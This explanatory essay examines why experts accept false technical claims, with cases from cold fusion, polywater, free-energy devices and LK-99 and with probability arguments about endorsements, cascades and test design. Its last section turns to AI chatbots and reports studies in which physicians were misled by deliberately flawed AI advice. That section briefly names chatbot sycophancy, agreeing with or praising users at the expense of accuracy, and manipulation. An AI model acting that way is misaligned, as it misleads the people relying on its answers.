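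*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes an experiment on three groups. The first group, 81 novices, found explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience. Students taking a neuroscience course did too, so an introduction to the subject wasn't enough to make them resist it. Neuroscience experts did not find these explanations more satisfying, and Eriksson notes that they sometimes found them worse.

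The effect on non-experts has held up in another series of experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, which *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises. People who compared a good explanation with a bad one usually picked the good one, but tended not to when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical vocabulary.

O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracín (2021) studied trust in science, which technical training might encourage. In four online experiments, they gave American adults false stories about either a fictional virus built as a weapon or genetically modified food causing cancer. People who trusted science were more likely to believe and share a story when it contained scientific references than when it didn't. Reminding people to evaluate claims critically reduced belief, while reminding them to trust science did not. The participants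 were members of the public, so the study can't show whether a virologist would have believed the virus story.

Everyone has to trust other people's science. Prebys says his audience can't tell real physics from imitation physics by how it sounds, and shows them the titles of two papers. The real one is "Quantum modified mooses", by well-known physicists.

### Why familiar sales devices work on trained readers

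The experiments tested single features in a few minutes of reading or listening, whereas promoters of doubtful inventions have years and combine several techniques. No comparable experiments isolate these techniques, so the explanations below are inferences from what happened in the cases.

Some false claims persuade experts by starting from a real effect and stretching it too far, as Casimir Inc. does with the force between metal plates. Confirming the real part can make a reader more confident in the rest, but a chain of reasoning holds only if every step does. If a reader is 99 percent sure of each of nine steps and gives the tenth a 1 percent chance, their average confidence is 89 percent, but the chance that all ten hold is below 1 percent if the steps are independent.

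The error in claims that a car can run on water is in the energy balance. Electricity does split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and hydrogen does burn. But splitting a kilogram of water takes about 16 megajoules, and burning the products returns the same amount. An engine that turns 30 percent of that heat into motion recovers less than 5 megajoules, so the car can't produce enough electricity to split its next kilogram of water.

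A live demonstration appeals to people who have learned to trust observation over argument. The nineteenth-century inventor John Keely publicly demonstrated a motor supposedly driven by energy from the ether, and sold shares in it. After his death in 1898, Prebys says, *Scientific American* inspected his home and found pipes running through hollow furniture legs to a tank of compressed air in the basement. People who watched the motor run could not tell what powered it without such an inspection. Similarly, television coverage of a later "water" car reported that it used four ounces of water, without answering Prebys's question of how much petrol it used.

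Engineers and scientists are also surprisingly willing to accept secrecy, because many of them have worked under it. Pons and Fleischmann cited their patent applications when they withheld details of their cells. This can be a legitimate reason, since inventors who publish before applying can lose the right to a patent. The reason is much weaker once the application has been filed, and it never prevents an outsider from measuring what goes into a closed box and what comes out. Nor does a granted patent prove that an invention works. In 2006 the US Patent Office issued one for a motor and alternator that would supposedly keep generating electricity after the user disconnected the battery.

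Some promoters invite experts to find the mistake, as Steorn did when it advertised for a jury of sceptics. The invitation makes the promoter look open and shifts the work to the critic, whose failure to find a fault can then look like support. But if an engineer with one afternoon finds the fault in a third of false devices, the other two-thirds will pass, along with all the genuine ones. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a device is genuine by only 1.5, which would raise odds of one in a million to about one in 670,000.

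Examiners may also go wrong because they don't know a relevant fact. Prebys quotes a man whose extensive experiments seemed to support Newman's motor. He only later discovered that AC power depends on more than voltage and current, so more hours with the same meters would not have helped him.

Promoters can also persuade experts by repeatedly promising that a product will ship soon. In 2002 Thomas Bearden, whose device supposedly drew energy from the vacuum, promised a commercial version in about a year. In 2005 he said he still needed at least $10 million to develop it. Engineers know that real products are often late, so each delay seems ordinary, and talk of factories suggests that the science is already settled. But the delays are more informative when counted together. If a genuine project met each new deadline half the time, it would miss five in a row only once in 32 attempts, whereas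 a device that can't work will miss them all.

Simple arithmetic shows that some of these schedules are implausible. Genesis World Energy, which said it could extract energy from water, announced in March 2003 that it would be making two million units a day by the end of 2004. At $3,000 each and 250 working days a year, that would have meant annual sales of $1.5 trillion. The company also gave its device's output in "kilowatts per day", which is not a unit of power or energy. Investors still put in about $2.5 million. Its president, Patrick Kelly, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud and received a five-year sentence, but the case concerned his personal spending of company money, not whether the technology worked.

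### The pioneer whom experts mocked

Promoters also compare themselves to scientists whom experts once ridiculed. In Gizmodo's *Why Do People Believe in Pseudoscience?*, the psychologist Julia Shaw says people are misled partly because they trust the underdog. She is writing about the public, but the comparison may work especially well on scientists, who learn their field's history partly as a series of overturned opinions. Prebys himself names plate tectonics, relativity and quantum mechanics as ideas that began on the fringe.

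Examples of correct ideas that were ridiculed don't show that a ridiculed idea is likely to be correct. To judge that, an investor needs to know what share of ridiculed ideas turned out to be correct, which requires also counting the ones that turned out to be wrong.

Suppose that inventors and scientists make 1,000 radical claims, of which 10 are true, and that experts mock 900 of the 990 false claims and all 10 true ones. Of the 910 mocked claims, 10 are true, or 1.1 percent, barely more than the 1 percent of all claims that are true. If the experts mock only 8 of the true claims, the figure falls to 8 in 908, or 0.9 percent. Mockery is evidence for a claim only if experts mock true claims more often than false ones, and even then it is very weak evidence unless the difference is large.

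These figures are invented, but the failures that the comparison leaves out are easy to find. Prebys gives a partial list of ten US patents that people have cited in support of perpetual motion. Historians of science have little reason to mention such patents, so readers trying to think of ridiculed inventors will mostly remember the ones who were right.

Having been right before doesn't prove that a person's new claim is true. Nikola Tesla, whom Prebys calls a patron saint of the free-energy world, was right about alternating current, which Thomas Edison opposed, but Tesla later said he had built a working death ray.

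By the same calculation, critics have little reason to use ridicule as an argument, because the drop from 1 percent to 0.9 percent in the example is almost no evidence against a claim. Geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s largely because of measurements of the sea floor, including matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges.

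## How do endorsements, rivalry and money spread a false claim among experts?

Few experts check a technical claim entirely on their own. They hear about it from someone they trust, and they notice who else has accepted it. Relying on others this way is usually sensible, because a competent colleague's opinion is evidence. But that opinion is weak evidence if the colleague only saw what everyone else saw, or was copying someone else.

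### What six endorsements are worth

Suppose a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, and experts who examine it judge correctly 70 percent of the time. An expert will then endorse it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, about 2.33, which is how much more probable an endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by this ratio, so after six of them

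odds = (1/99) × (0.7/0.3)⁶ ≈ 1.63

This is a probability of about 62 percent.

Now suppose that all six experts watched the same demonstration and based their opinions entirely on it. A hidden battery that fooled one of them would have fooled them all, so their endorsements count as one, and the probability rises only to about 2 percent.

Even independent endorsements can mislead if nobody hears about the refusals. If a promoter shows a false claim to 20 such experts, an average of six will endorse it. An investor who sees only those six endorsements may calculate a 62 percent probability that the claim is true, although including the other 14 opinions would put it far below 1 percent.

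Fame makes other people more likely to follow an endorsement, but it doesn't necessarily make the endorsement better evidence. An eminent scientist working outside their specialty might judge correctly only 55 percent of the time, in which case their endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true from 1 percent to 1.2 percent.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people set aside their own evidence and adopt a view because others did. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. In its model, people decide one after another, and each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people did, but not why.

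We can apply the model to investors in the same unlikely device. Suppose each would receive 100 times their stake if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so they break even on average if it has a 1 percent chance of working. Each investor privately checks the device and is right 70 percent of the time.

1. The first investor's check is favourable. The probability rises to 2.3 percent, so she invests.
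2. The second can tell that her check was favourable. If his own is favourable too, he invests. If it is unfavourable, the two cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
3. The third sees that both invested. Allowing for the possible coin toss, he puts the probability at 3 percent. An unfavourable check would lower this only to 1.3 percent, so he invests whatever his check shows.

Everyone after him is in the same position. The hundredth investor has no more reason for confidence than the third, because nobody can tell from the 97 decisions in between what those investors found. With these numbers, about a quarter of false claims would eventually attract every later investor. Because false claims are much more common than true ones, 97 percent of the claims that everyone backs would be false.

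Investors can avoid this by sharing what they found as well as what they decided. Contrary evidence then accumulates until it outweighs the early successes. But an investor may prefer to keep the results of a costly check private, and newcomers may assume that a large earlier investment followed a thorough check. Industrial Heat bought rights to the E-Cat and later said it could not reproduce the results, so its purchase was poor evidence that the device worked. The value of Donut Lab's funding as evidence likewise depends partly on whether any investor tested a cell that the company hadn't chosen.

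A backer may also be making a long-shot bet. Toyota and the Japanese trade ministry continued to pay for cold fusion research after most American agencies had stopped, with the ministry committing $30 million over four years. The physicist David Goodstein thought they were accepting a short-term risk for the chance of a large payoff (*Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, 1994). They could have made that bet even if they thought the effect was probably not real.

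If the first person to speak is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second will copy them immediately, and a cascade starts from one opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore expected a scientific theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters. They also suggested that patients seeking a second medical opinion consider not telling the second doctor what the first one said.

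Cascades are fragile because they contain little information. In the model, a single public result can stop people from following automatically, even if it is slightly weaker evidence than one person's private check. Scientists are also better placed than the people in the model because they can read each other's evidence and repeat experiments, but no physicist has time to examine the evidence for every major theory.

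### Races for priority

A scientist who waits for a careful check may lose the credit to someone who doesn't. Pons and Fleischmann feared that Steven Jones would get the credit for cold fusion if they waited. The physicists who heard their claim had just seen an apparently impossible result turn out to be real. In 1986 two researchers in Switzerland found a material that superconducted at a surprisingly high temperature, and within months others found materials that did so at about 100 kelvin, though the accepted limit had been about 35. Goodstein thought this episode prepared scientists to give cold fusion a chance.

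The race also affected which results people heard about. According to Goodstein, laboratories that seemed to succeed held press conferences, while most that failed quietly moved on. If 100 laboratories look for an effect that doesn't exist and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about five will think they have found it. A scientist following the news may then hear of five confirmations and very few of the 95 failures.

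Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist and an old friend of Goodstein's, came under this pressure at a government laboratory near Rome. His group put titanium shavings in deuterium gas and repeatedly changed the temperature. Often they detected nothing, but twice their instrument indicated bursts of neutrons. The second burst came on 17 April 1989, and by the next morning Scaramuzzi was at a press conference, flanked by two government ministers. He had insisted on giving a technical seminar first, but it took place only hours after the result.

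Scaramuzzi's agency, ENEA, had gone four months without funding and was borrowing from banks to pay its staff. Within days of the announcement, Parliament approved its budget and Scaramuzzi received a promotion that Goodstein considered long overdue. Visiting experts later suggested that humidity, temperature changes or power surges had produced the neutron signals, which his group denied. By then, ENEA's budget and prestige depended on cold fusion, so it could hardly stop his work. Goodstein describes Scaramuzzi as a man of "unflinching integrity", and these events don't imply that he was dishonest.

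### Rivalry between disciplines

With cold fusion, two chemists had apparently done cheaply what physicists had failed to do with hundreds of millions of dollars, which made it easy to dismiss the physicists' criticism as self-interested. Suppose a chemist thinks cold fusion has an even chance of being real. If he is certain that physicists will attack it if it is false, and 90 percent sure they will attack it even if it is real, their attack lowers his estimate only from 50 to 47 percent.

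Considering only who objected is a mistake. The physicists had also given a reason, the missing neutrons, which a chemist could check whatever the physicists' motives. Two of the claimants, Jones and Scaramuzzi, were physicists themselves.

### Polywater

Belief in polywater spread among scientists twenty years before cold fusion, and its literature has a clear beginning and end. In 1962 the Soviet scientists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very narrow glass tubes was thicker and denser than ordinary water and froze at a much lower temperature. Some chemists proposed that its molecules had joined into a polymer.

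For years few people outside the Soviet Union paid attention to polywater, partly because the papers were in Russian. In 1969 an American team published an apparent confirmation in *Science*. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 55 publications on polywater from 1962 to 1968 and another 55 in 1969 alone. The total more than doubled the next year, and the number of authors rose and fell almost exactly in step with the number of papers.

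Polywater's unusual properties turned out to come from contaminants, including material dissolved from the tubes. Denis Rousseau, a scientist at Bell Labs, found that the infrared spectrum of polywater closely resembled that of his own sweat. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities were responsible.

Laboratories that used the same method to prepare polywater could contaminate it in the same way, so their confirmations were less independent than they appeared, even though each had made its own sample. The samples were also tiny, which made impurities hard to measure.

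Ackermann compared this literature with the one on cold fusion over periods of thirteen years:

| | Polywater, 1962–1974 | Cold fusion, 1989–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| All publications | 445 | 1,309 |
| Busiest year | 132 (1970) | 320 (1990) |
| Two years later | 56 | 96 |
| Four years later | 5 | 65 |

The literatures on polywater and cold fusion both grew and shrank quickly. Cold fusion lost a larger share of its publications in the first two years after the peak, but then declined slowly, while polywater almost vanished. One likely reason is that critics could analyse a drop of polywater and show what was in it. No single fault explained all the reports of excess heat in cold fusion, so each new report needed its own explanation.

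The counts include critical papers, so they don't measure how many scientists believed the claim. They also don't prove that a cascade occurred, because scientists who independently tested the claim and found contamination would also have produced a rapid rise and fall. Rapid growth by itself doesn't show that a field is mistaken. Research on pulsars, which are real, grew quickly in 1968 and 1969, and Ackermann had no way to recognise a failed field before it collapsed.

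A chemist who read several confirmations of polywater in 1969 and decided to study it could have been objective and still wrong. American Scientist's *Case Studies in Pathological Science* attributed the false conclusions about polywater and cold fusion to a loss of objectivity, which may describe some of the people involved.

### How a rejected field continues

In December 1993 about 250 scientists met in Hawaii for the fourth international conference on cold fusion and presented more than 150 papers. Goodstein thought that the normal process of criticism had broken down, which allowed crackpots to flourish. Mainstream scientists no longer paid attention. The researchers saw themselves as "a community under siege" and tended to accept one another's experiments and theories at face value, because open disagreement might help their critics.

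Goodstein saw an example that month, when Scaramuzzi described the conference to physicists in Rome. Several groups had found excess heat only with heavy water, but others had reported it with ordinary water too. That should have caused a serious argument, because it suggested that either the measurements or the explanation was wrong. Scaramuzzi said only that these results had "not been consolidated".

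Cold fusion was a little less isolated than Goodstein suggested when he wrote that refereed journals almost never published its papers. Ackermann counted 60 cold fusion papers in major indexed journals in 1993 and 41 in 1994. But their audience had narrowed. General science journals such as *Nature* and *Science* accounted for 18 percent of the indexed papers in 1989 and about 3 percent in 1993. By then, about half were in journals of nuclear science and technology.

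Other groups on the edge of physics have the opposite problem. Their members disagree freely but have no way to settle their disagreements. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo studied these groups through 17 interviews and visits to three conferences for *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017). They found that many members opposed scientific consensus itself, and one leader called it "detrimental and dangerous". The researchers call this attitude pathological individualism, which means valuing individual brilliance without accepting that a community must judge it.

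Many of the members had technical backgrounds. At least 11 of the 31 speakers at one 2014 conference had trained as engineers. The average age in a database of dissident scientists was 65, compared with the early forties for permanent physics staff at British universities. Collins and colleagues suggest that retired scientists have time for unpaid work and no career to lose. These figures, like the counts of engineers among creationists, don't measure how common such views are among engineers generally.

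Some members explained their rejection with conspiracy theories, including an antisemitic one about physicists who defend Einstein. Someone who believes such a theory will expect their work to be rejected whether it is right or wrong, so they will learn nothing from the rejection.

Collins's team also describes ideas that are past their sell-by date, meaning that scientists once debated them and then stopped without decisively refuting them. Supporters can truthfully say that nobody has completely disproved such an idea. But researchers have limited time, and a long record without a breakthrough is a reason to work on something else.

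### Did exclusion make the problem worse?

Messinger and colleagues read Goodstein's account as describing what happens when scientists exclude work too harshly and too soon. Exclusion can reinforce itself. If able critics leave, bad work goes unchallenged, which gives other scientists a reason to stay away.

Mainstream physicists also rely on endorsements to decide whom to hear. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes how arXiv, the website where most physicists post their papers before peer review, keeps out unwanted work. From 2004 it required new authors to be endorsed by established ones. ArXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". Moderators also move some papers into a "general physics" category, which physicists know to treat with caution but outsiders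 may not. This filtering saves a great deal of time, but a newcomer with a correct and unusual idea may not know anyone who can vouch for it.

Scientists across the world tried the experiment in 1989, before the field became disreputable, so exclusion does not explain cold fusion's initial failure to win acceptance. Goodstein contrasted cold fusion with high-temperature superconductivity, where any competent laboratory could follow the published recipe and see the effect. He thought Pons and Fleischmann would very likely have won a Nobel prize if their recipe had worked as reliably.

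Goodstein did not believe in cold fusion, but he trusted Scaramuzzi's competence and found some of the later experiments impressive. He wanted accomplished rivals to try to prove them wrong. Google's team eventually did something similar, though with more sympathetic motives, and found no cold fusion.

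## When is an implausible claim worth testing, and what makes a test count?

Google spent about $10 million looking for cold fusion and did not find it, but the philosopher Huw Price still thinks the search was worthwhile. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he argues that scientists dismiss some unlikely claims too quickly because they fear for their reputations and forget to consider what they would lose by being wrong.

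### The reputation trap

Price calls cold fusion a reputation trap. Scientists outside the field stay away because their colleagues may think less of anyone who approaches it with an open mind. Those inside it have already lost their standing, so few people read their evidence. Price says the reasoning is circular. Scientists ignore new results because cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they regard it as pseudoscience because attempts to replicate it failed in 1989.

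The evidence for the trap is mostly testimony. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory that took up the subject, said that people who had tried it before considered it "a career ender". Messinger and colleagues quote Robert Duncan, the physicist who changed his mind after visiting an Israeli laboratory for television. He said an angry professor from a leading university rang him afterwards and refused to go through the data. Although these accounts come from people who favour the research, the pressure they describe is plausible. It doesn't show that the neglected results are right.

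The biologist Jerry Coyne replied to an earlier version of Price's argument in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). He pointed out that scientists rushed to replicate cold fusion in 1989 and failed. He added that whoever confirmed it would win a Nobel prize, which ought to attract people to the field.

Coyne is right that cold fusion got a hearing, although a hurried one. His point about the Nobel prize is weaker, because only a success would win it, while everyone who investigates risks their reputation. If each researcher has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding and one in ten of damaging their career, about 100 researchers will damage their careers for each prize. A young scientist might sensibly stay away even if the search were worthwhile for everyone else. A large company or a professor with a permanent post has less to lose.

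### What a mistaken dismissal costs

Price's main argument, which he later made with Messinger and Metzler, is that we would lose far more by wrongly dismissing cold fusion than by testing it and finding nothing. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the general rule that the worse a possible loss is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The piece is about the dangers of artificial intelligence, but he applies the same rule to missed benefits.

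Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists should consider the consequences of their errors, as everyone else has to. She compares an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with a court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

Douglas's argument is about how much evidence people should require before they act, not how likely a claim is to be true. Messinger and colleagues use it to argue that the 1989 US government panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing interesting was going on. But as the panel's preamble noted, supporters could explain away any failed experiment, so no panel could have closed the subject by this standard.

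Price suggests that any claim of this kind with at least a 5 percent chance of being true deserves serious attention. He says his critics accepted this principle but thought cold fusion was much less likely than that. In reply, he points to the large number of published reports and to the 2004 government review, in which one of the 18 reviewers, or more than 5 percent, was completely convinced. But a panel of 18 may well include one enthusiast for a false claim, so the share of reviewers who are convinced is not the probability that the claim is true. The large number of reports is also weaker evidence than it seems if the same weaknesses in measuring heat affect many of them.

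A claimant can also make a test seem worthwhile by promising a larger benefit. Suppose a laboratory will spend $20,000 on testing a device if the expected benefit, meaning the size of the benefit times its probability, is greater than that. An inventor has one chance in a billion of being right. If he promises a benefit of $1 billion, the expected benefit is $1, and the laboratory turns him away. If he promises $100 trillion, the expected benefit is $100,000, and the laboratory has to test his device, although he has produced no new evidence. Someone other than the claimant therefore has to estimate the benefit.

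One of Coyne's readers pointed out that funding agencies always have more proposals than money, so they have to consider the chance of success as well as the payoff. If 1,000 inventors all promise unlimited clean energy and a laboratory can test only ten of their claims, it can't choose by the size of the promise. It has to compare how plausible the claims are and how much they would cost to test.

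### What a pass is worth

Suppose a device has one chance in 10,000 of working. In a laboratory's test, 90 percent of working devices pass, and so do 5 percent of those that don't work. The table shows the expected results of this test and a much stricter one for a million such devices, of which 100 work.

| | Ordinary test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false devices that pass | 5% | 0.01% |
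| Genuine devices that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| False devices that pass, out of 999,900 | 49,995 | about 100 |
| Chance that a device that passes is genuine | 0.18% | 47% |

A device that passes the ordinary test is still almost certainly false. Making the test more sensitive would hardly help, because even if every genuine device passed, the chance that a passing device is genuine would rise only to 0.20 percent. Nearly all the improvement comes from stopping false devices from passing.

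The ordinary test is more useful when a device fails it, because the chance that the device works then drops from one in 10,000 to about one in 95,000. A cheap test like this can therefore give good reason to drop a claim, but not to believe it.

Repeating the ordinary test helps if its errors are independent. In that case, the chance that a device is genuine rises from about 3 percent after two passes to 37 percent after three. But if a device that doesn't work passed because someone entered the wrong setting in a thermal camera, it will pass again whenever anyone uses that setting, so repeated tests need different instruments and people.

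Testers tend to underestimate how often false devices pass, because they count only the errors they know about. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that an estimate of a very small probability has to allow for a mistake in the reasoning behind it. In 2011, for example, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Random error would have produced their result less than once in a hundred million attempts, but the cause was a loose optical cable.

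Suppose testers calculate that random error would let only one false device in a million pass. If there is a 1 percent chance that their method has a flaw they have missed, and such a flaw would let half of all false devices through, a false device's chance of passing is really about 0.5 percent. A device that passes then has less than a 2 percent chance of being genuine. To reduce a false device's chance of passing to 0.01 percent, the testers would have to be sure that the chance of a missed flaw was no more than one in 5,000, which few laboratories could honestly say about a single test.

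The same caution applies to sceptics who call something impossible, since their argument may contain a mistake. Price's physicist friends told him that a hidden route to nuclear energy at room temperature was very unlikely but that no watertight argument ruled it out. The case against over-unity devices is far stronger. If such a device has one chance in a billion of working, passing even the strict test raises that chance only to about one in 110,000, so the testers should keep looking for the error.

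### Testing, investing and believing

A claim can be worth testing even if it isn't worth believing or investing in. Suppose the device with one chance in 10,000 of working would be worth $1 billion if it did. The ordinary test costs $20,000. About one device in 20 passes it and goes on to a separate, stricter test costing $200,000, so the average cost is about $30,000 per device. If 90 percent of genuine devices pass each stage, the expected benefit is about $81,000 per device, so the testing is worthwhile.

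Investing $10 million after the ordinary test is a bad bet, because a 0.18 percent chance of $1 billion is worth only $1.8 million. After the device passes the strict test from the table, the chance is worth about $470 million, so the investment makes sense even though the device is still slightly more likely to be false than genuine.

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, planned its cold fusion programme in stages, with broader research to follow only if someone produced a repeatable experiment.

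Price argued that the field deserved attention, but he also went on to believe some of its claims. He had bet several critics that Andrea Rossi or Brillouin Energy, a Californian company, would produce fairly convincing evidence of excess heat within three years. In March 2019 he gave up on Rossi but thought Brillouin very probably had what it claimed, because a tester at the research institute SRI International had written three favourable reports. Three physicists judged the bets that year and ruled against him on both Rossi and Brillouin, though they were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved attention.

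By 2022 Price put the chance that the Japanese company Clean Planet was really producing nuclear heat at 80 percent or more. He asked readers to use a timeline from the company's website to judge the probability of three explanations: the claims were true, the company had made a gross error, or someone was being deceptive. This is a reasonable start, but readers also need to know how often mistaken companies publish such timelines. If they do so as often as companies with working products, the timeline isn't evidence either way.

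### What a good test needs

The value of a pass depends mainly on how few false devices get through, so each part of a good test should block one of the ways they get through. The percentages here are invented and add up to the 5 percent in the ordinary test.

| How a false device passes | False devices that pass this way | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| It draws power that nobody measures | 2% | The testers' own power supply and meters |
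| An instrument misreads the output | 2% | A dummy device, measured in the same way |
| The testers see what they expect, or choose the result afterwards | 0.7% | Blinding, and a result fixed in advance |
| Someone cheats | 0.3% | An examiner who looks for tricks |

Careful measurement can't make up for a failure to prevent cheating. If the testers prevent every cause of a false pass except cheating, 0.3 percent of false devices still pass, and a device that passes has only a 3 percent chance of being genuine.

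**Power and instruments.** Testers should bring their own power supply and choose their own meters. Using no outside power at all is better still, and the physicist and science writer Ethan Siegel put this first among his five demands for a test of Rossi's E-Cat, quoted in Why Evolution Is True. He also wanted a closed calorimeter, a search for gamma rays, an analysis of the fuel before and after, and a team with no connection to Rossi. Gamma rays would help show that the heat was nuclear, but testers can establish that there is extra heat without them. The team's independence also matters for the fuel analysis. Rossi helped load and remove the fuel in the Lugano test, so the reported changes in it were weak evidence, although his involvement doesn't show that he did anything improper.

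**A dummy device** should look the same as the real one but lack whatever supposedly makes the real one work, like the E-Cat tube without its powder. The testers should compare the two at the same power and, for a device that heats up, at the same temperature.

The test should be blinded, so that the people taking the measurements don't know which device is real and which is the dummy. Someone else can label the devices A and B, swap the labels at random between runs, and record each swap. A tester who is guessing has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of identifying the real device 14 times in a row. The chance of guessing correctly on all of the dozen photographs that Robert Wood proposed for N-rays would be 1 in 4,096.

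Before the test, both sides should write down what counts as a pass, how long the test will last and which measurements will decide it. If the testers can choose afterwards among 20 unrelated measurements, each with a 5 percent chance of a false success, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. The claimant should also agree beforehand that the device can work under the test conditions, which makes it harder to blame those conditions if it fails.

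A test needs someone who looks for tricks, and that person should have a say in its design because, as Project Alpha showed, a cheat may handle the equipment before the test begins.

These requirements also apply to Price's proposal to offer a large prize for the first reliable replication of cold fusion. One of Coyne's readers objected that rewarding only success would encourage bias. If 10,000 people entered and only one had a working device, the ordinary test would produce about 500 false winners and the strict test about one. The organisers could reduce the bias by having people with no stake in the prize run the tests and paying them the same whatever they find.

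### LK-99

According to the forum post *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, three researchers in Seoul posted a paper on 23 July 2023 about a compound of lead, later known as LK-99. They said it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127°C, so it would have needed no cooling. Laboratories could check this claim quickly and in public.

The claim that LK-99 was a superconductor was unlikely to be true, but the possible benefit was enormous and testing it was cheap. The paper gave a recipe, the ingredients were ordinary, and many laboratories already had the furnaces and meters. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published before August 4* (2023) stood at 52 percent and resolved as yes on 1 August, nine days after the paper appeared.

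People also bet on whether the claim was true in prediction markets, where the price of a share reflects the probability that traders give to an event. Someone therefore had to write down what would count as success. *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* required zero electrical resistance, a phase change (usually seen as a sharp jump in heat capacity), and the expulsion of magnetic fields, along with evidence that the laboratory had made essentially the same material. Polymarket's *Is the Room-Temp Superconductor real?* (2023), which had about $5 million in trades, required two independent replications by the end of the year.

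At the end of July 2023, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* found it encouraging that two large prediction markets were within one percentage point of each other. Metaculus gave a much lower probability, probably because it asked whether the first attempt at replication would succeed, not whether any would. The markets rose into the 40s and 50s, but by 28 August they had dropped to between 5 and 10 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) concluded that the markets had been "dumb".

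A negative result doesn't by itself show that a price of 45 percent was a mistake, but the blogger had better evidence that it was. The best physicists he knew had been very sceptical all along, and on one site the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records, while those in favour came mostly from unknowns. He thought the prices had followed media excitement. The agreement between the two markets meant little if traders in both were reading the same news. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets, says they are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge.

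The experiments settled the question. The Seoul group had seen resistance drop sharply at about 104°C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised this as the temperature at which copper sulphide changes structure, and the LK-99 recipe produces copper sulphide as an impurity. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then compared two samples, and resistance plunged in the one that was mostly copper sulphide but not in the one that contained only a little. The impurity could imitate two of the three signs in the market's criteria, a sharp drop in resistance and a jump in heat capacity, although the resistance did not reach zero.

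The group had also released a video of a fragment partly floating above a magnet, with one edge still touching it. An ordinary magnetic material can do that too. Derrick van Gennep, a former Harvard physicist, made what amounted to a dummy device by gluing iron filings to a pellet of graphite, and filmed it behaving the same way. By the middle of August, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart had grown crystals of LK-99 without the copper sulphide and found that they were insulators, with a resistance of millions of ohms.

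## How far have AI systems been shown to mislead experts?

Technically trained people now get many technical claims from AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A chatbot can mislead people through unintentional error, such as citing a paper that doesn't exist. It can also mislead them through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy. A third way is deliberate manipulation, in which someone instructs or trains the system to change people's minds whether or not the claim is true.

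Nearly all the experiments on experts concern errors. The experiments on manipulation have mostly used students and members of the public.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

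*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The physicians given flawed recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice ranked the correct diagnosis first about 62 percent of the time on the other three.

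The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. But every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, and the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, which probably raised its scores. A physician who ignored the flawed advice could therefore have scored lower than that group without being misled. The trial can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much came from the lack of good advice.

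A study of mammograms has the same limitation, but it also shows how much experience helps. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly, so even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

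*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants much less accurate than they were unaided. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system displayed a visual explanation.

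### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

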